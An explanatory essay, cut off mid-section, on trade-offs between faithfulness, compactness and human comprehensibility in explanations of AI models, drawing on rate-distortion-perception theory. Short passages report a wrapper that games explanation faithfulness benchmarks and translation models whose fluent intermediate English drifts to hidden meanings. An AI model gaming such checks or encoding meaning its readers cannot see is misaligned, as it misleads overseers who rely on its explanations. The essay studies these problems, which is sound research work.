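# Trade-offs between faithfulness, compactness and human comprehensibility in explanations of AI models

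## What do faithfulness, compactness and comprehensibility mean, and how is each measured?

Explainable AI, or interpretability, is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain why a model produces its outputs. It is needed because a neural network is a long list of numbers adjusted automatically during training, and nobody can work out the reasons for an output by reading them. An explanation may be a text, a rule, a list of input features or a simpler model, and the reader should learn something from it about the model's behaviour or internal state. People usually want an explanation to be true to the model (faithfulness), short (compactness) and usable by its reader (comprehensibility).

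Take a bank that screens loan applications with a small neural network. The network has 20 inputs, such as income and monthly debt, and 5,569 weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The bank could give a loan officer a two-line rule ("Refuse if debt payments exceed 40% of income. Otherwise approve."), a list of forty rules, or the weights themselves. With made-up but unremarkable figures for agreement, the comparison looks like this:

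| Explanation | Same decision as the network | Length | What a loan officer can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-line rule | 84% of applicants | 512 bits | Apply it from memory |
| Forty-line rule list | 96% of applicants | about 20,000 bits | Look up one applicant, but not hold the whole list in mind |
| The 5,569 weights | 100% of applicants | 178,208 bits | Nothing without a computer |

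The weights are perfectly faithful but useless to the officer, while the two-line rule is easy to use but wrong about 16 applicants in 100. The shorter explanations in this table are also easier to use, but that isn't always the case. Running the forty-line list through a file compressor would make it take up less space but leave it unreadable to the officer. Adding a worked example to each rule would make the list longer and easier to use.

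US law requires a lender that refuses an applicant to send a notice stating the principal reasons. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the notice must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, partly so that no lender can hide a discriminatory reason behind an innocuous one. It should also let the applicant see where the application fell short, so one short document has to be both faithful and comprehensible.

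### What the explanation is about

A refusal notice is a local explanation because it covers one decision. A global explanation covers the whole model, for every possible applicant. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks methods for explaining language models as local or global, and 16 of the 24 entries in its table are purely local. An explanation can also describe a single activation, the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes one position of its input.

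The choice between a global and a local explanation strongly affects the trade-off. One line may be exactly right about one applicant and others much like them, even though two lines cannot reproduce the bank's network over all applicants. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of formulas for properties of explanations, gives this as the premise of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a complex one in the neighbourhood of a single input. An impossibility proof about global explanations therefore does not apply to local ones. However, readers may apply a local explanation to cases it does not cover, and even a thousand accurate notices may not be enough to understand the network.

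### Faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly, so all existing measures of faithfulness are indirect.

The plainest stand-in is agreement with the model's outputs, usually under the name fidelity. A rule list can make predictions of its own, so one runs it and the model on the same inputs and averages the error:

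average error = (1/n) Σ L(f(x), E(x))

Here f(x) is the model's output on input x, E(x) is the explanation's output, n is the number of inputs and L is a penalty for disagreement. The percentages in the loan table are scores of this kind. They depend on which applicants are included in the average, and they can make an explanation look more faithful than it is. If the network relies on postcode, and debt tends to be high in the postcodes that count against applicants, the debt rule will usually agree with the network even though it misstates how the network decides.

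A list of important features makes no predictions, so researchers test it by deletion instead. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that mark the words supporting their answers, proposed the two standard scores. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives its original answer on the full input, and r for the part of the input that the explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

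sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose the network gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.90, and the explanation names debt and a missed payment. If those two values are replaced with those of a typical approved applicant, the score drops to 0.30. Comprehensiveness is the size of this drop, 0.60, and higher is better. If those two values are kept and all the others are replaced instead, the score is 0.85. Sufficiency is the drop from 0.90 to 0.85, or 0.05, and lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite.

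Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. Suppose an applicant has two problems, either of which would be enough for rejection. An explanation that names only one of them scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other problem remains after the named one is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts are general. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third score, infidelity, which checks whether feature weights predict the size of changes in the output, can disagree about which of two explanations is better. They argue that this happens because a list of features can be read as different claims. It might mean "the decision depends on these" or "these are enough for the decision", and a faithfulness score has a definite meaning only after somebody picks one. That seems right, and it means that any theorem about "faithfulness" applies only to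 a particular version of it.

Deletion scores are also easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) targets *ERASER*'s scores with a wrapper around the model that detects whether words are missing from the input and changes the output accordingly. On a set of yes/no questions, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations from 0.09 to 0.73, while the model's score on the task stayed at 58.4. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with large language models, which may keep predicting a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, because they fall back on what they learned in training. An unchanged answer could then mean that the explanation was wrong, or only that the altered text triggered some different behaviour.

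An activation needs another kind of test, and reconstruction error supplies it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one of which turns an activation h into text while the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

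FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The double bars stand for distance and h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect recovery scores 1. Their NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models score 0.6 to 0.8. This is the faithfulness measure closest to what coding theorists call distortion, the error between an original and its recovered copy. But it compares vectors rather than claims, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, and a text with a false sentence can still lead the second model to the right vector. The score also doesn't reward text for being readable to a person.

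### Compactness

Bits are the most general unit of length. For text, people more often count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. For rule lists, Subhash and colleagues collect several counts: the number of rules, the number of conditions in the longest rule, and the total number of conditions. The length of a feature list is the number of features with nonzero weight. If every feature has some weight, one can compute how evenly the weight is spread, since a list in which three features carry nearly all the weight is effectively short.

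Researchers who study activations often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. They usually measure compactness by counting the active features. This count leaves out much of the information a reader needs. Picking one feature out of a dictionary of 65,536 takes 16 bits, its weight takes more, and the reader also needs the dictionary, with a label for each entry. Any compactness figure depends on what the reader is assumed to have already, so two figures are comparable only if they are based on the same assumption.

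One measure in the survey, from Nguyen and Martínez, links length to faithfulness. It is the smallest number of features needed to keep the expected error below a chosen tolerance.

Subhash and colleagues define compactness as the mental effort required to understand an explanation, but concede that the formulas for it all measure size. Size and effort need separate names because a compressed rule list can be smaller yet harder to understand.

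### Comprehensibility

The best-known measure of comprehensibility is simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs when given an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) separates two forms. In forward simulation, the person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and the explanation, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes, which is harder to do by guessing. People can often guess a model's answer without an explanation, so the useful measure is the improvement in accuracy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calculates this as accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without them. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. In *Keeping Parts Honest*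 (2026), for example, participants looking at pictures of birds succeed when they choose the species that the model chose.

Simulatability is a flawed measure of comprehensibility because it also depends on faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor is a human or a language model acting as judge. A loan officer who understands the two-line rule and applies it without error will still mispredict the network's decision for 16 applicants in 100, because the rule differs from the network in those cases. To measure comprehension alone, one would compare the officer's answers with the rule's output instead of the network's.

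Task performance measures whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one, so it is less directly tied to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show how this measure can mislead, using a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

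Response time and workload measure effort. Researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and other factors. Response time and workload are not very informative without accuracy, because someone who skims an explanation and misunderstands it can also answer quickly and report a low workload.

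Ratings are even easier to collect. People or a language model score an explanation for clarity or usefulness. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o judged explanations on six aspects, including clarity and sufficiency. Language models can also replace people in simulation tests, but Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) that these simulators can score well without using the explanation. The model under study was right on half of their test items and wrong on the other half, so a simulator that just solved the task correctly would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when given only the task description and the class names. When the researchers hid the class names, a dummy explanation that only revealed them scored highest. Subhash and colleagues hold that only user studies can truly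 measure how people cope with an explanation, and this evidence supports them for now.

### Why plausibility is something else

Human ratings mostly measure plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's main argument is that researchers should separate plausibility from faithfulness. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people judge explanations by what they think the model ought to do.

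An explanation can match human judgement better yet score lower on faithfulness. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared the words that a model's attention weights pick out with those that LIME picks out. Attention matched human-marked words better (0.417 against 0.280 on their agreement score), while LIME did better on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that researchers use human rationales as a gold standard, although explanations that resemble them may not score high on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Herrewijnen and colleagues review studies in which people found a language model's account of its own answer persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

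However, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* reports a positive correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility ratings and a faithfulness score, with larger models tending to do better on both, though the sample was small. A correlation across models would not show that a particular convincing explanation is true. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation. Subhash and colleagues also leave plausibility off their list of properties, because a faithful explanation that looks absurd has correctly exposed a problem with the model.

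### Four quantities

Proofs about explanations draw on three quantities from information theory and one from the theory of computation. The first is entropy, the average number of bits that the best code needs, near enough, to report the value of an uncertain quantity X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of the value x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The decision of a network that approves 90% of applicants has about 0.47 bits, since one can mostly guess it.

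Mutual information is the number of bits by which a message Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once Y is known. If X is a model's decision and Y an explanation, this is how much the explanation reveals about the decision. Mutual information stays exactly the same if somebody swaps every message for a code word from a secret codebook, so long as no two messages share a code word. A clear explanation and its encrypted twin get the same score. Comprehensibility is invisible to this quantity, and if it is to appear in a theorem, someone has to put it in separately.

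The rate-distortion function gives the price of accuracy:

R(D) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average d(X,X̂) ≤ D

X̂ is the copy that the receiver recovers, and d is the penalty for its errors. R(D) is the lowest average number of bits per item that can keep the average penalty within D. Codes that handle long batches of items together can get arbitrarily close to this minimum. R(D) never rises as D grows, because any code that meets a stricter limit also meets a looser one. Adding a requirement, such as that the copies look like real data, can raise the minimum.

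These three need a probability distribution, a population of things to describe. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object:

K(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x

The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object, and no algorithm can compute K for every object. K suits the global explanation of a single model, while entropy and the rate-distortion function R(D) suit a stream of decisions or activations.

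### The claim that no explanation has everything

Subhash and colleagues state, as something the literature has shown, that no single explanation will have all the good properties. They argue informally that faithfulness conflicts with simplicity, because the more faithful an explanation of a model too complex to understand becomes, the closer it gets to being a copy of the model. LIME minimises error plus λ times complexity, and the user sets the compromise by choosing λ. This shows that researchers expect a trade-off, but it doesn't prove that there must be one. The survey includes a counterexample, a small linear regression, which is its own explanation and is both faithful and simple. Since the claim is false for some models, a theorem needs a condition on the model.

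Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation loses information because it approximates the model, so by the pigeonhole principle it must deviate from the model on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead. Their argument can be made exact by counting, since there are only 2ⁿ different messages of n bits. If the models to be explained behave in more than 2ⁿ different ways, two models that behave differently must share a message, and a reader who decodes it will be wrong about at least one of them. This theorem is weak because it guarantees only one wrong answer, which could be one in a billion. It covers faithfulness and compactness but not human comprehensibility, because the reader could be a machine.

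A theorem about all three qualities would have to specify the class of models, the distribution of inputs, what the explanation is about, the measure of distortion, the unit of length, and what a reader can extract from a message. It would then have to prove that every explanation within a given length has at least a certain error for that reader. The literature has several formulas for most of these items, but for what a reader can extract, it has experiments on people instead. The theorem would therefore need a formula to represent the reader, and that formula would have to be justified.

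## How does a third requirement change the best possible code?

Image compression theory already has a formula that stands in for a human viewer. It addresses the blur that appears when engineers compress a photograph into very few bits and tune the system for the lowest average error. If the bits leave open whether a hair falls to the left or to the right, the guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two, which looks like nothing in a real photograph. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Wagner, 2022) mentions an older remedy from audio. Some MPEG audio coding fills the high frequencies with artificial noise instead of leaving them silent, and people sometimes prefer the result even though its measured error is higher.

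Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, turned the problem into mathematics. They kept the limit D on average error and added a limit P on how far the outputs, as a group, may differ from real data:

R(D,P) = the minimum of I(X;X̂) over all ways of producing X̂ from X with average d(X,X̂) ≤ D and δ(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Here p_X is the distribution of the originals and p_X̂ is the distribution of the outputs. δ is a divergence, meaning any score that is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Without its last condition, the formula is the rate-distortion function R(D). The case P = 0 is called perfect perception, or perfect realism.

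D limits the error between outputs and their own originals, while P limits the difference between the two groups as a whole, regardless of which output belongs to which original. A decoder that ignores the message and shows a random real photograph therefore has perfect realism but a very large error. Blau and Michaeli justify the group comparison by pointing to studies in which people try to tell real images from fake ones. If the two groups have the same distribution, nobody can do better than chance.

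### A source with two values

Suppose the bank wants to store its network's decisions in as few bits as possible and will accept some wrong entries. The network refuses one applicant in ten, so X is 1 (refused) with probability 0.1 and 0 (approved) otherwise. D is the share of wrong entries. P limits the gap between the share of refusals in the stored file and the true share. Blau and Michaeli solved this case exactly, for any share of refusals.

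With no limit on P, the bank needs no bits once it accepts 10% wrong entries, since it can write "approved" against every name. But that file contains no refusals. With P = 0, one entry in ten must be a refusal, and a bank that has stored nothing can only assign refusals at random. It will then be wrong about 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of applicants, so the rate reaches zero at a distortion of 0.18 instead of 0.10.

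The next table shows the best codes at 5% wrong entries, per 1,000 applicants:

| Decision and entry | No limit on P | P = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, entered as approved | 897 | 875 |
| Approved, entered as refused | 3 | 25 |
| Refused, entered as approved | 47 | 25 |
| Refused, entered as refused | 53 | 75 |
| Bits per decision | 0.183 | 0.223 |

The code without a perception limit saves bits by dropping refusals. Nearly all its errors are refusals entered as approvals, and its file shows 56 refusals instead of 100. With P = 0, every missed refusal needs an invented one to keep the total at 100, so the 50 errors split evenly. That settles the right-hand column, and the rate follows from it:

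I(X;X̂) = H(X) + H(X̂) − H(X,X̂) = 0.469 + 0.469 − 0.715 = 0.223 bits

where H(X,X̂) is the entropy of the four cases in the table. At 10% wrong entries the same calculation gives about 0.090 bits, against none without the limit.

If the rate is fixed at 0.183 bits per decision, perfect realism raises the share of wrong entries from 5% to about 6.3%. With no bits, it raises the share from 10% to 18%. The increase is largest when bits are scarce, and it disappears when there are enough bits for a perfect copy, because a perfect copy already has the right distribution. A looser limit has a smaller effect. If P = 0.05, the file may contain anything from 5% to 15% refusals. The limit then doesn't change the required rate until 5.6% of entries are wrong, and the rate reaches zero when 14% are wrong.

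Blau and Michaeli found the same pattern in images. They trained 98 encoder-decoder pairs of neural networks on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. At two bits per picture, an encoder can send only four different messages. Pairs trained only for low error produced four blurry shapes. Pairs also trained for realism produced crisp, varied digits, but most of these were not the digit in the original picture.

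### Why the curve must rise

Blau and Michaeli's first theorem has three parts. The first is that R(D,P), like R(D), never rises as the limits grow looser.

The second part is that R(D,P) is convex, so the average of two settings of (D,P) needs no more bits than the average of their rates. The proof randomly mixes the best codes for the two settings. The mixture's error is the average of the two errors, and its mutual information is at most the average of the two. This part assumes that the divergence is convex, meaning that a mixture of two sets of outputs is no further from the real data than the two sets are on average. Most common divergences satisfy this.

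The third part proves that there is a trade-off. The curve for perfect realism cannot coincide with the ordinary rate-distortion curve, so at some level of error, realism requires extra bits. The proof uses the case where no bits are sent. The lowest-error decoder then outputs only the values whose average distance from a random original is smallest. In the loan file, it outputs "approved" every time. If some real values are not in this set, the outputs cannot have the real distribution, and a decoder that does match the distribution must have a higher error.

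This argument only works if some real values are better blind guesses than others. A fair coin doesn't meet this condition, because "always heads" and a random guess are both wrong half the time. Setting the probability to 0.5 in Blau and Michaeli's formula makes the two curves coincide at every error level. So even here the conflict isn't universal, although the exceptions are rather special.

The theorem holds for almost any measure of distortion, so engineers cannot remove the trade-off by finding a better measure. Blau and Michaeli checked this by repeating the digit experiment with a distortion measure that also compares the internal features of an image classifier. The trade-off was somewhat weaker but still there.

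R(D,P) is defined by a formula about mutual information, so its relation to real codes has to be proved separately. Blau and Michaeli proved that no code can use fewer than R(D,P) bits per item. Because codes that reach the ordinary curve are known to exist, this is enough to show that the trade-off is real. They left open whether any code can reach R(D,P), and Theis and Wagner (2021) showed in *A coding theorem for the rate-distortion-perception function* that codes can. In their construction, the encoder and decoder use the same random numbers to generate the same list of realistic candidate outputs, and the encoder sends the position of a candidate that suits the input. This takes less than R + log₂(R + 1) + 5 bits for a single item, where R is R(D,P), and the overhead per item approaches zero as sequences get longer. Their proof covers any set of limits on the joint distribution of originals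 and outputs, so it would also apply to a third requirement other than realism if that requirement can be written in that form.

### At most double, or exactly double?

Blau and Michaeli's second theorem bounds the cost of perfect realism when distortion is squared error:

R(D,0) ≤ R(D/2,∞)

where ∞ means no limit on P. In other words, at any given rate, perfect realism at most doubles the squared error. The proof builds a code that does this. Take the best ordinary code, with output X̂, and let the decoder replace X̂ by a random draw X̃ from all the originals that could have led to it, each with its proper probability. The draws have exactly the distribution of the originals. Once X̂ is known, X and X̃ are two independent draws from one distribution whose mean is X̂, and the average squared distance between two such draws is twice the average squared distance from one draw to the mean.

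In the loan file, each entry of the ordinary 5%-error code is wrong with probability 0.05, whether it is an approval or a refusal, so the construction flips each entry with probability 0.05. This raises the share of refusals from 5.6% to exactly 10% and the share of wrong entries to 9.5%. The construction isn't the best available, because the table above shows that 0.183 bits are enough for perfect realism with 6.3% of entries wrong.

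Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, nevertheless proved that requiring perfect perceptual quality exactly doubles the minimum distortion. The two results are consistent because they cover different codes. Blau and Michaeli's R(D,P) requires each output, taken by itself, to have the right distribution. Yan and colleagues require a whole sequence of outputs to have the same distribution as a whole sequence of originals, and their encoder and decoder share no random numbers. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function*, worked out how these conditions interact, calling the item-by-item condition weak-sense perfect quality and the whole-sequence condition strong-sense.

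The whole-sequence condition is much more demanding. At 0.183 bits per decision, a file of 1,000 decisions has about 2¹⁸³ possible messages, so a decoder without random numbers can produce only about 2¹⁸³ different files. A real bank would typically produce one of about 2⁴⁶⁹ files. Any single line can still be a refusal a tenth of the time, but 2¹⁸³ files are too few to match the distribution of real files. The decoder therefore has to add randomness, and the question is whether the encoder has access to the same random numbers.

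A small example from Theis and Agustsson (2021), in *On the advantages of stochastic encoders*, makes the difference visible. A point lies somewhere on a circle of radius 1, with every position equally likely, and the encoder may send one bit. Chen and colleagues go through the cases:

- With no realism requirement, the bit tells which half of the circle the point is in, and the decoder outputs the average position for that half. This average lies inside the circle, where no real point ever is. The mean squared error is 0.595.
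- With perfect realism and only private random numbers, the decoder picks a random point in the right half. The error is 1.189, exactly double, and no code of this kind does better.
- With shared random numbers, both sides first rotate the dividing line by the same random angle. The bit tells which side of that line the point is on, and the decoder outputs the middle of that half of the circle. Over many rounds the outputs cover the circle evenly, and the error is only 0.727.

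The shared random number helps because the encoder can use it to calculate where the decoder will place its output, and choose the bit accordingly. If the decoder's random number is private, it adds an error that the encoder cannot compensate for.

For long sequences under perfect realism, the formulas from Chen and colleagues and from Wagner give the errors below. The last column is for a Gaussian source (numbers drawn from a bell curve) with variance 1.

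| What must look real | Shared random numbers | Wrong entries in the loan file at 0.183 bits | Squared error, Gaussian source at 1 bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Not needed | 5.0% | 0.250 |
| Each item by itself | Not needed | 6.3% | 0.268 |
| The whole sequence | Unlimited | 6.3% | 0.268 |
| The whole sequence | None | 9.5% | 0.500 |

The last row shows Yan and colleagues' doubling. In the Gaussian column, 0.500 is exactly twice 0.250, but in the loan column, 9.5% is slightly less than twice 5%. Chen and colleagues explain that Yan and colleagues' formula is exact only if the decoder without a realism requirement may output any number, not just 0 or 1. If that decoder writes 0.05 and 0.95 in the loan file instead of 0 and 1, its squared error drops from 0.05 to 0.0475, and 0.095 is exactly twice that.

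Wagner's theorem gives the trade-off for every amount of shared randomness, from none to unlimited. For the Gaussian source without shared randomness, perfect realism adds half a bit per item at any error below the variance. With unlimited shared randomness, it adds about 0.018 bits per item at an error of 0.1, and less at smaller errors.

The exact doubling also depends on perfection. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, give the lowest error for the whole-sequence condition without shared randomness when P can be more than zero:

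lowest error = D(R) + (√D(R) − √P)²  for P below D(R)

D(R) is the lowest error at rate R without a realism requirement. The divergence is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest average squared distance the outputs must move to match the real distribution. At P = 0, which requires perfect realism, the formula gives 2D(R), or 100% more error than D(R). If P is a quarter of D(R), the increase is only 25%, so most of the extra error comes from the last stretch towards perfect realism.

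### What randomness does in the new problem

In the older problem, with only rate and distortion, a fixed-length code never needs randomness. Wagner explains that at least one setting of a random code's random numbers must give an error no worse than the code's average, so one can fix that setting. This works for any distortion that is an average of scores for single pairs of original and output, even if each score is the median verdict of a panel of people. But realism in the sense of P is a property of the whole group of outputs, so fixing the random numbers can destroy it.

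Wagner doesn't regard shared randomness as hard to supply. An encoder can put a short seed in its message, and both sides can generate the same pseudo-random numbers from it. He measures the amount needed because it shows how much the new problem differs from the old one.

How much the best code changes depends on the version of the new problem. Chen and colleagues proved that under the item-by-item condition, when both D and P are above zero, long codes with no randomness can get arbitrarily close to R(D,P). The unpredictability of the other items in the sequence replaces the random numbers. So randomness matters a great deal when a single image must look real or a whole sequence must match exactly, but it doesn't matter when a long sequence must look roughly right item by item.

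### One encoder, several decoders

The doubling construction changes only the decoder and keeps the ordinary encoder, which is designed without regard to realism. Yan and colleagues proved that, in their setting, an encoder that is optimal for squared error alone is also optimal for perfect realism. They tested this on MNIST by training an encoder and decoder for squared error, freezing the encoder, and then training a second decoder purely for realism. At four bits per image, the squared error rose from 0.0424 with the first decoder to 0.0874 with the second, close to the predicted doubling.

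Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Rate-Distortion-Perception Representations for Lossy Compression*, showed that for a single Gaussian number, one encoder can serve every balance between error and realism with no penalty. Chen and Khisti note that in this case the best outputs for different values of P are scaled versions of one another. For other sources, Zhang and colleagues proved an approximate version for squared error. With an encoder tuned for error alone, achieving perfect realism at most doubles the error, and the resulting error exceeds that of the best possible code at that rate by at most half the variance of the source.

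In experiments the loss was smaller than these bounds allow. On MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, Zhang and colleagues took encoders trained with some weight on realism and trained new decoders for other balances. The results were very close to those of encoders and decoders trained together. *Universal Representations for Classification-enhanced Lossy Compression* (2025) reports the same for MNIST.

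The encoder does matter in some cases. An image has many components, and some of them, such as those for fine texture, vary little. An ordinary code gives these components no bits when the rate is low. Chen and Khisti report that for a Gaussian source with several components, the best code gives every component some bits once the realism limit has any effect. In *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) calculated how much error a single encoding for all values of P adds. It adds at most 29% of the source's total variance, and the resulting error is at most about a third above the best possible. With no shared randomness it adds no error, which agrees with Yan and colleagues.

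So the message can stay nearly the same while the decoder determines how realistic the output looks. The realistic version contains no more information about the original than the blurry one, and at low rates much of its detail is made up. Zhang and colleagues warn that a face reconstructed this way from very few bits could lead to a false identification. A viewer of the blurry version can at least see that detail is missing.

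### Does a divergence measure what people see?

Blau and Michaeli's theorems hold for nearly any divergence, and they leave open which one best matches human perception. This generality makes the result strong, but it also means the proofs don't depend on how people see. The loan file satisfies every condition of the theorems, although nobody finds a column of zeros and ones natural to look at. Blau and Michaeli admit that "perception" is a somewhat inappropriate word for a binary source.

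Chen and colleagues raise a more basic objection. People judge one picture at a time, while a divergence compares whole distributions. A divergence often can't be used to judge a single picture, because two different distributions can produce the same one. In the circle example, a single output looks right if it lies on the circle, however often other outputs land elsewhere. If realism requires only this, the decoder can use two fixed points at opposite ends of the circle. Its error is then 0.727, the same as the shared-randomness code, and it needs no random numbers. Realism still raises the error from 0.595, the value without any realism requirement, but the increase is far less than a doubling.

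Chen and colleagues also offer a partial repair, which is to measure how often each value occurs in a single long output and compare those frequencies with the real distribution. When D and P are above zero, this gives exactly the same function R(D,P), so the theory still holds when outputs are judged individually. But they call this test at best a first-order approximation to how people judge images, because it ignores patterns. An image with its pixels shuffled would still pass. They conclude that the theory needs a more convincing definition of perceptual quality.

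That objection casts more doubt on the size of the trade-off than on its existence. In the circle example, every version of realism increases the error, but the increase ranges from about a fifth to 100%. Chen and Khisti, in a September 2026 overview, list several rival forms of the perception limit and stress that the best achievable performance depends delicately on which one is chosen. In video, for example, if all the frames up to the present one must have the right joint distribution, motion looks consistent, but a mistake in an early frame carries over into later ones because correcting it would look like a jump. If each frame only has to look real by itself, the decoder can correct its mistakes, but the video is less consistent from frame to frame.

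## Does that result carry over to explanations?

Lossy compression involves an original X, a message Z and a copy X̂, and explanations fit the same pattern. X is the behaviour or activation to be explained, Z is the explanation, and X̂ is what the reader recovers from it. If the bank's network refuses an applicant because of debt, X is that reason, Z is the refusal notice, and X̂ is the reason the applicant infers from the notice. Distortion measures how far the inferred reason is from the actual one, and the rate measures how much information the notice carries.

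Researchers have already used versions of this translation. *Zorro* (2021), a method for explaining graph neural networks, treats the selected part of the input as a compressed signal. It keeps that part, fills in the rest at random, and counts a distortion whenever the network's prediction changes. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023) looks for explanations that maximise I(Y;Z) − β I(X;Z), where Y is what the reader has to predict and β sets the penalty on complexity. The translation fits an NLA most closely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that an NLA replaces the code with an English description. In an NLA, X is the activation, Z is the text and X̂ is the rebuilt activation.

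### The perception limit leaves the message alone

The perception limit P applies to X̂, but comprehensibility concerns Z and the person reading it. Blau and Michaeli define R(D,P) using only the original and the copy, so Z doesn't appear in the formula. That makes sense for photographs, because nobody looks at the bits in an image file, but in an explanation the message is the part that people read.

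Yan and colleagues do include the message in their version of the problem, and measure the rate by the message's entropy. But the best encoder for squared error remains optimal under perfect realism, so the message need not change, and a more realistic decoder won't make an unreadable message readable. R(D,P) therefore cannot measure what must be given up to make the message readable, and a theorem about explanations needs some other condition in place of P.

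### Three candidate conditions

There are at least three ways to write such a condition:

- Human-like text: δ(p_Z, p_text) ≤ P, so the explanations as a group must resemble text that people write.
- A fixed reader: X̂ = g(Z), where g stands for a human reader and the designer can change only the encoder.
- A plausible copy: δ(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P, so what readers come to believe must look typical of the real thing.

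Requiring human-like text rules out strings of digits and gibberish, and a language model can estimate how well a text meets the condition. But a sentence can be perfect English and stand for something other than its ordinary meaning. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, demonstrated this with two translation models in a chain. One turned French into English, the other turned that English into German, and the researchers rewarded the first model when the second assigned a high probability to the correct German. They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

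| Training | French to English | French to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model trained separately | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second model trained further | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both trained further, reward for German only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| The same, plus a reward for likely English | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| The same, plus a reward for matching a picture | 23.7 | 27.9 |

The pair got better at its task when rewarded only for its German, but its intermediate English deteriorated. A reward for likely English reversed much of this decline, but not all. Lee and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with an imagined pair that uses a sentence about democracy to mean two elephants and a lion. The sentence would pass any test of whether it is English. Real drift can be subtler: in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a trained speaker sometimes used "tree" to refer to the ground.

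Fixing the reader addresses this problem. Ordinary coding theory lets the designer choose the encoder and decoder together, and *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) similarly models conversation as a speaker and a listener jointly optimising their code. But a loan applicant has not agreed on a code with the bank's software, and takes its words in their ordinary sense. When the reader g is fixed, a message's score depends only on what that applicant recovers from it.

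This seems to be the best of the three conditions, but nobody has a formula for g. The applicant, the loan officer and the engineer are different readers, so a result for one may not hold for the others. As with simulatability, a wrong X̂ could mean that the text was false or that the reader misunderstood it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a partial substitute for g. They describe a limited reader by a family V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. If f[z] is the probability distribution that rule f gives for X after seeing message z, the remaining uncertainty and the usable information are

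H_V(X|Z) = the minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](x)

I_V(Z→X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Z)

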